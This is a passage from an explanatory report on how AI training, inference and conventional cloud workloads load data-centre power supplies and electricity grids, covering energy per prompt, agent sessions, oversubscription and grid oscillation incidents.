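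*EasyRider*, a 2026 design from Stanford University, handles both with one unit per rack. A filter made of coils and capacitors removes changes faster than about 4 Hz. A battery covers the slower ones, and its electronics respond directly to the rack's current without waiting for software. When the rack's power drops, the battery takes up the whole difference and then reduces its share by about 10% per second, so the grid has about 30 seconds to adjust. The energy that the battery handles is

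energy = size of the drop ÷ rate of adjustment

An 8 kW drop at a rate of 0.1 per second takes 80 kJ, or about 22 Wh. That is about 0.3% of the roughly 7,400 Wh that the prototype's battery holds.

The team calculated how much the battery reduces swings at each frequency. Its effect begins at about 0.016 Hz and grows in proportion to frequency, so only about 4% of a 0.4 Hz swing would reach the grid. The same reduction would cut swings of 10 to 15 MW at the Virginia site to about half a megawatt.

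The prototype is rated at 10 kW, a tenth or less of the power of a modern AI rack. The team tested it on a scaled-down copy of the curve that Choukse and colleagues published and on a small training job. The prototype kept every change in power below 10% of its rated power per second. If every rack stays within such a limit, the whole site does too, because the site's rate of change cannot exceed the sum of the racks' rates. Jensen and colleagues, from the same group, show how a similar filter could hold their 40 MW cluster to 2 MW per second.

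In a test on a server with two old GPUs, EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler computation. Much of the difference came from the filler program's 41-second warm-up, which would hardly matter in a run lasting weeks, so the 10.5% from Choukse and colleagues' simulation is a better guide to the possible saving.

The parts for the prototype cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt, which would come to $10.5 million for a 30 MW cluster. The team estimates that avoiding waste equal to 5% of the cluster's electricity use would save $1.3 million a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The equipment would then pay for itself in about eight years, or in about four if it avoided 10.5%. The prototype's battery is much larger than it needs to be, and a production version should cost less. A model of battery ageing predicts a life of about 60 years on a recorded H100 job and about ten years on one with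 deeper and more frequent swings, but no one has yet run the battery long enough to confirm either figure.

Nvidia has added capacitors to the power supplies of its newer GB300 racks. According to *EasyRider*, they smooth power changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds, so smoothing a one-second dip still requires the power floor or a battery.

### Observed harms and simulated harms

Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on how data centres behave electrically and found that almost all the studies of resonance are simulations. The simulated loads are either artificial or based on computing logs from inside a data centre, and few studies use measurements from the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also found that most proposed remedies had been tested only on models that nobody had checked against a real facility.

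Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled training loads with cycles of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz on simplified versions of two North American grids. Oscillations grew when the loads varied within a narrower range of frequencies and when single sites were larger. Spreading sites across the grid could also make oscillations worse, because the sites then caused them at several of the grid's natural frequencies. Krajacic and colleagues found that two data centres can reinforce or partly cancel each other's effect, depending on their location and timing. Under some conditions, large enough swings destabilised a grid that was stable without them.

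These results depend on the assumed load. Ko and Zhu assume that power falls by an average of 30% during communication and note that measurements from the newest sites are not public. *EasyRider* gives an 80% drop for an H100, which would produce much larger swings. The drop recorded at the Virginia site was smaller than both of these figures.

Cheerla and Yogarathnam list three recorded cases of oscillation at data centres:

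| Site | Frequency | Cause | Recorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW training site, Virginia | 0.40 Hz | Training cycle | Overload warnings on one line |
| Data centre, Virginia | 14.7 Hz | Input stage of the UPS | Voltage oscillation for about two hours |
| Meta data centre | 49 and 71 Hz | Server power supplies interacting with the building's wiring | Oscillation at racks and switchboard |

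Only the first case comes from the rhythm of AI training. The data centre in the second case was not a training site, according to the second Dominion paper. None of the three entries lists damage to a generator.

The larger harms that researchers cite come from other equipment. In January 2019, an unstable generating unit at a Florida power plant produced swings of about 200 MW until operators shut it down. Choukse and colleagues describe the event as a warning of what large training jobs could do, and report that it caused no serious disruption. *EasyRider* appears to describe the same event, but attributes it to an oscillating load and says it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. Choukse and colleagues are more specific about the source, and by their account the event is evidence that a 200 MW swing can spread across a grid, but not that it breaks generators. The sudden disconnection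 of data centres after grid faults is a different problem, with much larger recorded effects.

The lack of recorded damage is only partly reassuring, because utilities may not detect every oscillation. The US Department of Energy warns that some of the frequencies could interfere with equipment at nearby power plants. NASPI, a group that works on grid measurement, notes that utilities installed phasor measurement units mainly to detect oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz. A unit that reports 30 times a second cannot show oscillations faster than 15 Hz, so it would miss most of the range in which generator shafts twist.

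## Production records of inference: energy per request and load per user

Inference load depends on how many people use a model and what they ask for, whereas training load follows the schedule of one computation. Only the company running a service can measure how full its batches are and how many machines it holds in reserve. Google's August 2025 study is the most detailed account from any such company.

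### How Google measured a prompt

The study covers text prompts to Gemini Apps, Google's AI assistant. Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every model that helps to answer a prompt, including the supporting models that classify prompts, route them and rank answers. They then identified the machines assigned to each model. Readings at the machines' power supplies gave separate figures for the accelerators and the host. Google's job records showed how long each machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it spent idle. For each model, the team calculated

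total energy = sum over all machines and hours of (machine power × time assigned × PUE)

energy per prompt = total energy ÷ number of prompts

They added up energy and prompts over at least a day, so prompts that straddled the start or end of the period made no real difference. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Wh per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 58% |
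| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle reserve | 0.02 | 10% |
| Building overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

Vahdat and Dean (2025) explain in *How much energy does Google's AI use?* that Google keeps the idle machines ready to handle sudden increases in traffic and to take over when other machines fail. This reserve accounts for a larger share of machine time than of energy, because an idle machine draws less power than a busy one. Machines would be idle around 30% of the time if an idle machine drew a quarter as much power as a busy one, and a little under 20% of the time if it drew half as much.

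Google also calculated a narrower figure, counting only the active accelerators in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt. This gives 0.10 Wh, compared with 0.24 Wh for the full count. Across all of Google's data centres the accelerators used 0.14 Wh, so choosing the most efficient sites accounts for 0.04 Wh of the difference. The host, the idle reserve and the building account for the other 0.10 Wh.

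Dividing Google's total by the accelerators' share gives a multiplier of 1.72 for scaling up a bench result. Bahi applied it to the 0.10 Wh figure and got 0.17 Wh, which is still 28% too low. The multiplier accounts for equipment the test left out, but not for chips being busier in the test than in ordinary service.

### What the median leaves out

Google's median is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy of the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models by it, and reported the figure for the model that serves the prompt at the halfway point. The median therefore doesn't show how much energy use varies among prompts to the same model, or how much energy the models above the halfway point use.

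Suppose an assistant sends 60% of its prompts to a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt, 35% to a larger one that uses 0.4 Wh, and 5% to a reasoning model that uses 10 Wh. Google's method would give a median of 0.2 Wh, while the mean is 0.76 Wh, almost four times as high.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts, with very long texts or on little-used models, take a disproportionate share of the energy, and that share changes a lot over time. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, accepts this reasoning but would have liked Google to also publish percentiles and energy per token. The median is useful to someone who wants to know how much energy an ordinary question uses. A utility needs the mean, because the load equals the mean multiplied by the number of prompts. Since the energy-intensive prompts pull the mean above the median,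 multiplying the median of 0.24 Wh by Google's total prompts would underestimate the load.

Mytton also points out that the study never defines a prompt. A one-line question and a question at the end of a long conversation each count once, although the model must take account of the whole conversation to answer the second. The study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app. It leaves out images, video, uploaded files, the AI answers in Google Search and the models that Google sells to other companies. It also treats the energy used by the network inside the data centre as negligible without giving a number.

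Training is the largest exclusion. The training energy attributed to each prompt depends on how many prompts a model answers before it is replaced. The estimated 310 GWh for Grok 4's training run, spread over a year of 2.5 billion prompts a day, would add 0.34 Wh to each prompt, more than Google's figure for answering one. Experiments before the final run would add more. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model, which is roughly consistent with this calculation. Training would add much more energy per prompt for a model with fewer users.

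### A 33-fold fall in one year

Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and a factor of 1.4 to busier machines. The model improvements include mixture-of-experts designs, arithmetic with fewer bits, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Smaller models also allow larger batches within the same delay limit.

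A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies a starting point of about 8 Wh. That is more than twice the 3 Wh that the researcher Alex de Vries estimated for a ChatGPT request in 2023, which other analysts now consider too high. Part of the fall may therefore reflect an unusually inefficient starting point. Under this method, the median would also drop suddenly to a small model's average if Google moved most users to it from a large model, even if neither model had become more efficient.

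The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. That decline applies to tasks of fixed difficulty, however, and users have moved on to longer tasks.

### Figures from other companies

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh. It is unclear whether this figure includes idle machines or cooling, or which queries were averaged. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Science News (*How much energy does your AI prompt use?*) that a rigorous figure would have to come with a range.

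Estimates from outside OpenAI are close to Altman's number. Microsoft researchers modelled a large, well-run service and found a median of 0.31 Wh per query, with half of the results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026). Bahi's database has 33 estimates for a short chat answer, ranging from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. The five that describe the default model of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a typical large service, all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Of these five, Google's comes from meters, three come from models, and one is Altman's statement. Their agreement makes the order of magnitude credible but doesn't confirm any single number.

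Companies disclosed little more in 2026. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* found no per-query energy figures from Anthropic, xAI, Perplexity or Microsoft's Copilot. Mistral, a French developer, has published emissions and water use per response but not energy. In October, Bahi could still find no company measurements for leading closed video models or agents. Outsiders have tried to produce better estimates. In September 2026, the consultancy Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, an open method that estimates a range for closed models.

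### From prompts to megawatts

Daily energy converts to average power for a service as it does for a group of people:

average power = requests per day × energy per request ÷ 24 hours

ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh per prompt, they would use 600 MWh a day, an average of 25 MW. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh, the average would be 35 MW. One ordinary large data centre could handle either load, and the higher one equals about 3% of the IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Amazon's New Carlisle campus.

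The operator has to build more capacity than the average load requires. If the service draws 25 MW on average but 35 MW in the busiest hour, and the operator keeps another fifth in reserve for failures and sudden bursts, it needs about 42 MW of equipment and grid connection. The reserve has to be added only when estimating capacity. Adding it to the 25 MW average would double-count the energy that idle machines use, which Google's 0.24 Wh already includes. Promising faster answers raises the capacity requirement further, because the operator has to use smaller batches and therefore more chips.

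If 1% of the 2.5 billion daily requests were agent tasks that used 30 Wh each, those 25 million tasks would use 750 MWh a day. They would add about 31 MW of average load, more than all the ordinary prompts combined at Google's figure of 0.24 Wh. The average energy per request would rise from 0.24 to about 0.54 Wh, but a median like Google's would not change.

Chat accounts for only a small share of the electricity that AI data centres use. In an IEA example, 10 billion queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each would use about 3.65 TWh a year, or 417 MW on average. Ritchie calculates in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that this would be only about 2% of the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Companies do not publish how the rest is used. The IEA lists training, video, agents and business use as possibilities. Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into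 other services, such as search summaries, advertising, translation and social media feeds, which people use without sending a prompt.

### Reasoning, video and agents

The IEA says reasoning, video and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text generation. It estimated the energy use of agents by scaling bench measurements of an open 70-billion-parameter model to a task of four to six successive model calls. Counting only the GPUs, a simple reply from that model uses 0.05 Wh and an agent task with reasoning uses 50 Wh, a thousand times as much. Reasoning alone and agents without reasoning use roughly 1 to 8 Wh.

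These figures come from the AI Energy Score, which inflates them by running one request at a time, but they exclude the energy used by the host server and the building. Ritchie suggests doubling them to cover a whole site, which would bring the agent task to 100 Wh. The IEA describes its agent figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

Bahi's reference values adjust published estimates to include the server and the building:

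| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Multiple of a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 | 3.6 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 14 |
| Answer about a 100,000-token input | 40 | – | 120 |
| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 360 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 440 |

By these values, the IEA's "hundreds or thousands" fits video and agents, but a typical reasoning answer uses only about 14 times as much energy as a short one. The evidence for these values is uneven. Nine of the ten reasoning estimates come from one modelling study, and the video estimates differ 220-fold because they cover models of very different size and quality. The agent value comes from one analysis of one person's use.

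### What agent sessions use

In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes eight weeks of using the coding agent Claude Code. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion processed tokens, an average of about 12 calls and 2.8 million tokens per prompt. He estimates that this used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh.

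One heavy user's 170 kWh over eight weeks averages about 126 watts around the clock. Someone who sent 100 ordinary prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would average one watt.

The estimate is very uncertain because most of the tokens in an agent session are old ones that the model rereads from the KV cache for every token it writes, and no provider publishes how much energy this takes. Hausfather's range assumes that reading a cached token takes between 1% and 25% as much energy as processing a new input token.

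*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code records, covering 752 tasks and 0.99 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 94.8% of the tokens, and the model read about 260 tokens from the cache for each token it wrote. The context grew 5.3-fold over a session but only 1.4-fold within a task, so most of what the model reread came from earlier tasks.

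The team then estimated the energy with two models. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator, bases GPU energy on output tokens alone and gave about 10 kWh. The team's own model also includes the energy used to read cached tokens and gave about 250 kWh. For a typical call, with about 153,000 cached tokens and 389 output tokens, EcoLogits gave 0.71 Wh and the team's model gave 11.5 Wh. Treating the cached tokens as new would have given 30.1 Wh.

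Neither estimate comes from a meter. The team's model had matched measurements of open models within 5–27%, but only for requests with 500 input tokens, several hundred times shorter than the contexts here. A third set of assumptions, from *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026), gives a result between the two. Couch is a software developer who runs two or three agents at a time. Bahi lists Couch's estimates as 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens. Applied to the engineer's main records, with tokens newly written to the cache counted as new input, these rates give about 63 kWh, or 83 Wh per task. Cache reads account for 59% of that total.

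Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every task in a fresh session would have saved about 60% of the energy. Users who don't need the material from earlier tasks can therefore reduce their energy use considerably without changing the model.

Luo and colleagues measured about 830 Wh per task, more than any of these averages, because their server worked on one task at a time. The server drew about 1.4 kW on average and took around 35 minutes per task. A provider that avoided the full 32-fold penalty for running without batches could cut the energy to about 26 Wh per task. Long contexts leave room for fewer requests in a batch, so real services probably achieve only part of that saving. Commercial models may also be much larger than the 27-billion-weight model in the test.

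The same 25 million agent tasks a day would therefore add very different loads:

| Energy per agent task | Basis | Added average load |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Wh | Earlier illustration, near the best case for batching | 31 MW |
| 50 Wh | IEA estimate, GPUs only | 52 MW |
| 83 Wh | Couch's factors applied to the engineer's records | 86 MW |
| 150 Wh | Hausfather's estimate | 156 MW |
| 830 Wh | Luo and colleagues' server, one task at a time | 865 MW |

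Energy use also depends on the design of the agent. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several set-ups on software tasks and three types of hardware. The set-up without an agent used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the one with several cooperating agents used the least in none.

Bahi calculates that if a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and delegated ten agent tasks a day, the average load would be about 63 GW, close to the average power that all the world's data centres are expected to draw in 2026. The short answers alone would need about 0.3 GW. Bahi offers these figures as illustrations of scale, and they assume no further gains in efficiency.

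### The shape of a day

Chat traffic rises in the morning and falls at night, following the hours when people are awake and at work. Load is steadier for a service with users on several continents than for one with users in a single country, because its users are awake at different times. Google's study does not show this daily pattern, because it adds up energy over whole days.

Electrical load does not necessarily follow traffic. Luo and colleagues' server drew almost as much power at one request per second as at 16. An operator who kept every server running overnight would therefore use almost as much power as at noon, and about three times as much energy per token.

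Operators can avoid this by concentrating the night's requests on fewer machines. Elsworth and colleagues describe software that moves models between machines in near real time as demand changes. The site's load then falls at night if the freed machines drop to idle power, but stays flat if they take on training or other work that can wait. A utility therefore cannot infer a site's daily load curve from the number of users alone.

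Agents change the load curve because, as the IEA notes, they can keep working when nobody is waiting for an answer. The size of the change depends on when people start them. Suppose chat draws 25 MW on average, with a low of 15 MW at night and a peak of 35 MW, for a load factor of 71%. Adding the 31 MW of agent tasks evenly around the clock would raise the peak to 66 MW and the average to 56 MW, for a load factor of 85%. If users instead ran all the tasks during ten working hours that included the chat peak, the agents would draw 75 MW, raising the peak to 110 MW and lowering the load factor to 51%. Both cases use the same energy, but the second needs a grid connection two thirds larger.

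Coding agents probably resemble the second case more closely when a developer supervises them through the working day. The heavy user in Ritchie's example starts four tasks an hour for six hours. At 100 Wh per task, that is 2.4 kWh a day, an average of 100 watts over 24 hours but 400 watts during those six hours. Running longer tasks overnight would move some of this load out of the peak. Since no user is waiting, the operator could also delay these tasks until there are enough to fill a large batch.

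Agents also divide the load differently between GPUs and CPUs. In Luo and colleagues' tests, almost half of the agent's tool calls were shell commands, which often start programs or software tests on the CPUs. On a shared service, other users' requests can fill the gaps that tool calls leave on the GPUs, but the programs agents start still need CPUs, often in the same kind of general-purpose servers that run conventional cloud work.

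## Cluster records: conventional cloud beside training and inference

Operators have logged the use of ordinary cloud servers for about twenty years, and more recently they have published similar records for GPU clusters.

### How busy ordinary servers are

In *The Case for Energy-Proportional Computing* (2007), Barroso and Urs Hölzle of Google charted processor use on more than 5,000 servers over six months. The servers were rarely idle or near full load. Most of the time their processors were 10–50% busy, the range in which they used the most energy per unit of work.

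Newer records look similar. *Coach* (Reidys, Zardoshti and colleagues, 2025) covers more than a million virtual machines on Microsoft's Azure cloud over two weeks in May 2024. A virtual machine is a share of a server that a customer rents as if it were a whole computer. Most machines that ran for more than a day used less than half of their processor capacity on average. These long-running machines were 28% of the total but accounted for 96% of the processor time customers reserved. The averages are based on the highest use in each five-minute interval, so true average use was lower still.

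Customers rent more than they use because they want room for bursts in demand or because the sizes on offer do not fit. Someone who needs 6 processor cores and 12 GB of memory may have to rent 8 cores and 16 GB. The provider also keeps some capacity unsold, so a whole server can be less busy than the virtual machines on it. Some servers can still be overloaded when average use is low. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (2025), which covers 30 days at the German software company SAP, shows widespread underuse, but on several servers virtual processors spent more than 40% of their time waiting for a physical one.

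### The power of an idle server

Cloud records usually contain processor use but not power, so researchers convert one into the other. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) does this for the processors in 3,989 servers at the Chinese company Alibaba, using a straight line between idle and maximum power:

power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

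The result depends heavily on idle power. In SPEC Power, an industry benchmark that measures servers at several levels of load, idle servers drew an average of 70% of their full-load power in 2006 and 16% in 2017, according to *16 Years of SPEC Power* (2024). Since then the share has risen for servers with Intel processors and fallen slightly for those with AMD processors, for reasons the study could not establish.

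Servers outside the benchmark can use a much larger share of their maximum power at idle. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) reports 251 watts at idle and a maximum of 460 watts for an Intel server (about 55%), and 204 and 310 watts for an AMD server (about 66%). Production servers of the same generation at a British research laboratory had similar ratios. Two add-in cards for networking and data processing accounted for 96 of the AMD server's 204 idle watts, which may explain part of the difference from the benchmark results.

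By the formula, a server that idles at 55% of its maximum power draws 68.5% of that maximum when it is 30% busy, so each piece of work takes 2.3 times as much energy as it would at full load. A server that idles at 16% would draw 41% when equally busy, and each piece of work would take 1.4 times as much energy as at full load.

High idle power also flattens the daily cycle, so some of the steadiness of conventional cloud load comes from inefficient servers. If utilisation rises from 20% at night to 50% in the day and averages 35%, servers with an idle share of 55% would vary between 64% and 78% of their maximum power, for a load factor of about 91%. With an idle share of 16%, they would vary between 33% and 58%, for a load factor of about 78%.

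### Why unrelated jobs smooth one another out

The number and variety of jobs account for the rest of the steadiness. More than 90% of the long-running virtual machines in the Azure record had busy and quiet periods within the day, but their peaks were spread evenly across the 24 hours. Their daily patterns were also fairly regular. When Reidys and colleagues divided the day into four parts, the peaks of 80% of the machines changed by at most 20 percentage points from one day to the next.

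How much of the variation cancels out depends on the number of jobs, N, and on the correlation between them, ρ, which is 0 for unrelated jobs and 1 for jobs that move in step:

variation of the total = variation of one job × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

Here variation means the typical departure from the average, as a percentage of the average. If 10,000 jobs each vary by 50%, their total varies by only 0.5% when the jobs are unrelated. If the correlation between jobs is 0.1, the total varies by about 16%, and adding more jobs barely lowers this.

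The load from conventional cloud jobs rises and falls over the day with their users' activity, but over a few seconds the jobs' power use varies almost independently. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Barrier to Bridge* that the whole electricity grid relies on this independence, which engineers call load diversity. For example, a heatwave makes a city's air conditioners run more, but their compressors still switch on and off at different moments. On lines that serve homes, customers' individual peaks typically add up to 1.4 to 3 times the highest load the line ever carries.

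### Connecting more servers than the supply could feed

Operators use the same effect inside the data centre. Barroso (2007), in *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, explained that they do so because the building can cost as much as the electricity it uses. A data centre then cost $10 to $20 for each watt it could supply to computing equipment. If a hall with a 10 MW supply never drew more than 8 MW, the unused part would have cost $20 million to $40 million.

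Operators therefore oversubscribe power by connecting servers whose combined maximum draw exceeds the supply. In the example, the hall could take 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 times as many servers before its highest load reached the limit. If too many servers became busy at once, software would cap their power by slowing the processors. Circuit breakers allow some time for this. A distribution panel in a Meta data centre might tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes, but a 40% overload would trip it within 60 seconds.

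Cloud companies can also sell the same processor capacity to several customers. Reidys and colleagues calculated that Azure could host up to 26% more virtual machines by placing ones with different busy hours on the same server. The higher utilisation uses up some of the spare power that oversubscription depends on.

### Training and inference clusters at a large cloud provider

Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, tested whether oversubscription would also work for language models. The team, mostly at Microsoft, ran several models on two servers with eight Nvidia A100s each and measured the GPUs' power every 100 milliseconds. They then collected power readings every two seconds from rows of racks in production clusters and compared them with the provisioned power, the amount the provider had set aside for each row.

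Training rows peaked at 97% of their provisioned power and inference rows at 79%. Within two seconds, power changed by as much as 37.5% of the provisioned amount in training and 9% in inference. Power use in the inference clusters, which answered live requests, also followed a daily cycle.

Individual servers differed much less. During inference, GPU power often reached or exceeded TDP in prefill, then settled lower in decode. Servers handle prompts at different moments, so these short peaks rarely coincide. Training GPUs also reached TDP, but they did so together, and their power fell to 20–75% of TDP between iterations, depending on the model.

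An inference row that peaks at 79% of its power supply has room for 1.27 times as many servers (1 ÷ 0.79), while a training row has room for only 1.03 times as many. Patel and colleagues simulated POLCA, a system that adds 30% more servers to an inference row. At the measured peak, the expanded row would need about 103% of the supply, so POLCA has to slow some GPUs briefly. In the server tests, lowering the GPUs' clock speed cut peak power by up to 20% and slowed inference by at most 7%.

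A remote command to change a GPU's clock speed could take 40 seconds to work, but the UPS needs power to fall within 10 seconds. POLCA therefore starts slowing GPUs before the row reaches its power limit, and has an emergency brake that nearly halts them within five seconds.

These percentages come from one provider, which released only selected data. *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), an earlier preprint of the study, put the spare power in training at about 10%, so articles that cite it may give a higher figure than the published paper. The spare share also depends on how much power the provider sets aside. The A100 server is rated at 6.5 kW but never drew more than 5.7 kW in the tests, so an operator could set aside about 12% less power per server, even in a training cluster.

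A simulation in *From Servers to Sites* (2026) suggests that inference can leave even more power capacity unused. It applies a record of Azure's language-model traffic to a row of 23 racks with a 600 kW limit. The row peaked at about 250 kW because each rack served its own stream of requests. If a news event or a shared schedule sent requests to all the racks at once, their peaks would coincide more often and the spare capacity would shrink.

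### Oversubscription at a training site

Meta has since oversubscribed power by a smaller margin at a site designed around training. Its 150 MW cluster has 60 main switchboards, each of which would supply 2.5 MW of IT equipment under the company's older planning rule. Ardestani and colleagues planned for 2.7 MW, or 8% more. Measurements taken once the GPUs were running allowed the team to raise the power limit on each one from 960 to 1,020 watts. The increase totals about 5 MW across 83,000 GPUs, and it made training 2–3% faster.

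The load was spread unevenly among the switchboards. More than half had at least 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. A large training job needs all its GPUs to run at the same speed, so the most heavily loaded switchboard limits the others. This imbalance left 5–10% of the power unused.

Capping power also reduces output more in training than in conventional cloud work. Suppose one panel feeds 1% of a cluster's processors and has to slow them by 10%. If the cluster's processors run unrelated jobs, the cluster loses about 0.1% of its output. If they all run one training job, the other 99% have to wait for the slowed ones, and the cluster can lose up to 10%. The waiting processors also draw less power, and the site cannot use the difference.

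Meta's software, Dimmer, therefore spreads each reduction across many GPUs and protects the largest jobs. It averages power over seven seconds to ignore brief spikes, and starts to lower GPU limits when a switchboard or panel nears 97% of its capacity. This let Meta use some of the power that the imbalance had left idle and raised the cluster's output by about another 2%.

According to *Lit Silicon* (2025), caps have a different benefit for training, where lowering the peaks narrows the power swings. Caps don't change the dips, which a power floor would raise.

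### GPUs that wait at high power

Most GPU clusters run many jobs rather than one giant one. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* covers 756 GPUs at a university, logged every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. The GPUs used 74,491 kWh, an average of 100 kW, which is 41.6% of what they would have used running at TDP throughout.

GPUs that served models to users were the most wasteful. Once a program had loaded, they were nearly idle 61% of the time, and those periods used 48% of their energy. GPUs running training jobs were nearly idle 13% of the time, which used 6% of their energy. Nvidia's L40S GPU drew about 110 watts while idle with a program loaded and 35 watts with none. In a separate test, GPU power stayed high even after 34 minutes of waiting.

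Because a university runs more small and experimental jobs than a commercial service, the team also replayed records of commercial traffic on its own GPUs. The GPUs used between 7% and 65% of their energy while waiting. Directing the requests to fewer GPUs cut energy use by up to 44% in one test, but the slowest responses took 80–93% longer.

### The three loads side by side

The table combines these records with the evidence on chips and training runs. "Unknown" marks a gap in the public record.

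| | Training | Inference | Conventional cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting resource | Arithmetic, with pauses for the network | Arithmetic in prefill, mostly memory bandwidth in decode | Processor capacity runs out first 69% of the time and memory 29%, in Reidys and colleagues' record |
| Power relative to rating | Rows peak at 97% of provisioned power, in Patel and colleagues' data | Rows peak at 79%, in the same data | One idle server draws 55–66% of its maximum; peak of a row unknown |
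| Load factor | About 75% for servers during a run, by Epoch AI's estimate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Speed of variation | Up to 37.5% of provisioned power in 2 seconds | Up to 9% in 2 seconds, plus a daily cycle | Over hours, following users; change within seconds unknown |
| Sensitivity to delay | Low | High for chat, lower for unattended tasks | High for online services, low for batch jobs |
| Freedom to move in time or place | Can pause at a checkpoint; Google has split runs between sites | Little in time for chat; operators can reroute requests when servers are full | Little in time, because of contracts; place unknown |
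| Need for backup power | Many sites have no UPS for their servers | Unknown | UPS indispensable, according to Song and colleagues |

### An AI prompt and a web search

Recent figures for an ordinary text prompt are 0.24 to 0.34 Wh, about the same as the 0.3 Wh that Google published for a search in 2009. The common claim that an AI prompt uses ten times as much electricity as a web search compares that 2009 figure with de Vries's 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request. Tenfold is no longer a sound estimate, but the current ratio is unknown because a search today may use less than it did in 2009.

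The IEA calculates that answering all the world's conventional searches with simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of the electricity that data centres use. Ten times the electricity of a search is far too low an estimate for heavier tasks. By Bahi's reference values, a reasoning answer uses as much electricity as 16 searches at 0.3 Wh each, and a coding-agent task uses as much as 500. Conventional search and AI also overlap now, because search engines use AI models to write summaries above their results.

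### An AI server and a CPU server

The eight-H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested drew about 7.9 kW while training a language model, 17 times the Intel server's 460-watt maximum. At idle, it drew 1.86 kW, about seven times as much as the Intel server. The AI server's idle draw is a smaller share of its maximum, about 22% compared with 55% for the Intel server, but only when no program is loaded on the GPUs.

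The difference in power per server also affects how well fluctuations average out. A 10 MW supply could feed about 1,200 of the AI servers at the highest power measured, or almost 22,000 of the Intel servers. Even if every machine did unrelated work, the larger group's total power draw would be smoother. The AI servers in a training run all work on the same job, which reduces the smoothing further.

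### Steadier by the day, more variable by the second

Of the three loads, a long training run varies least from hour to hour but most within a second or two. The IEA reports repeated swings of more than half of an AI server's rated power within one second, whereas Bashir and colleagues describe power demand in traditional data centres as changing over hours.

Training clusters can also draw power less steadily over several weeks. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) covers a cluster of 448 GPUs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from March to September 2021. About every two to five weeks, the cluster ran no jobs for a day, probably because of maintenance, and the GPUs' estimated power fell to 18 kW, which is what they draw when idle.

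Inference lies between training and conventional cloud, and it draws more power on weekdays than at weekends. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (Majumder, Yu and Xie, 2026) modelled inference sharing GPUs with jobs that can wait. It combined records of 98,000 jobs from MIT with 44 million requests to Azure's language models. Inference had priority, and the waiting jobs filled the remaining capacity.

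Power use varied less overall for the mixture than for either kind of work alone, because queued jobs filled the quiet periods. Changes over 15 minutes did not shrink in the same way. On busy systems they were largest at intermediate mixtures, because a burst of requests raises power immediately and the queue offsets only part of the increase. A utility could therefore see steadier demand over the day but still have to follow faster rises and falls.

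The model leaves out cooling and batteries, and its queued jobs come from a research cluster where many users run separate programs. A single frontier training run that fills a whole site would have no such queue, and its pauses between iterations are far too short for other jobs to run.

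## Grid incidents and trials

A data centre's grid demand can fall much faster than it does during the site's daily cycle of work. In most recorded cases, the site's own protection equipment switched it to backup power without warning the grid operator. In a few trials, companies have reduced the power use of AI clusters in response to signals from a utility.

### How backup power takes a site off the grid

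When a power line breaks or lightning damages it, a very large current flows into the fault and the voltage drops across the surrounding area. Circuit breakers normally disconnect the line within a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. Many faults are temporary, so the breakers then reconnect the line automatically. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers disconnect the line again.

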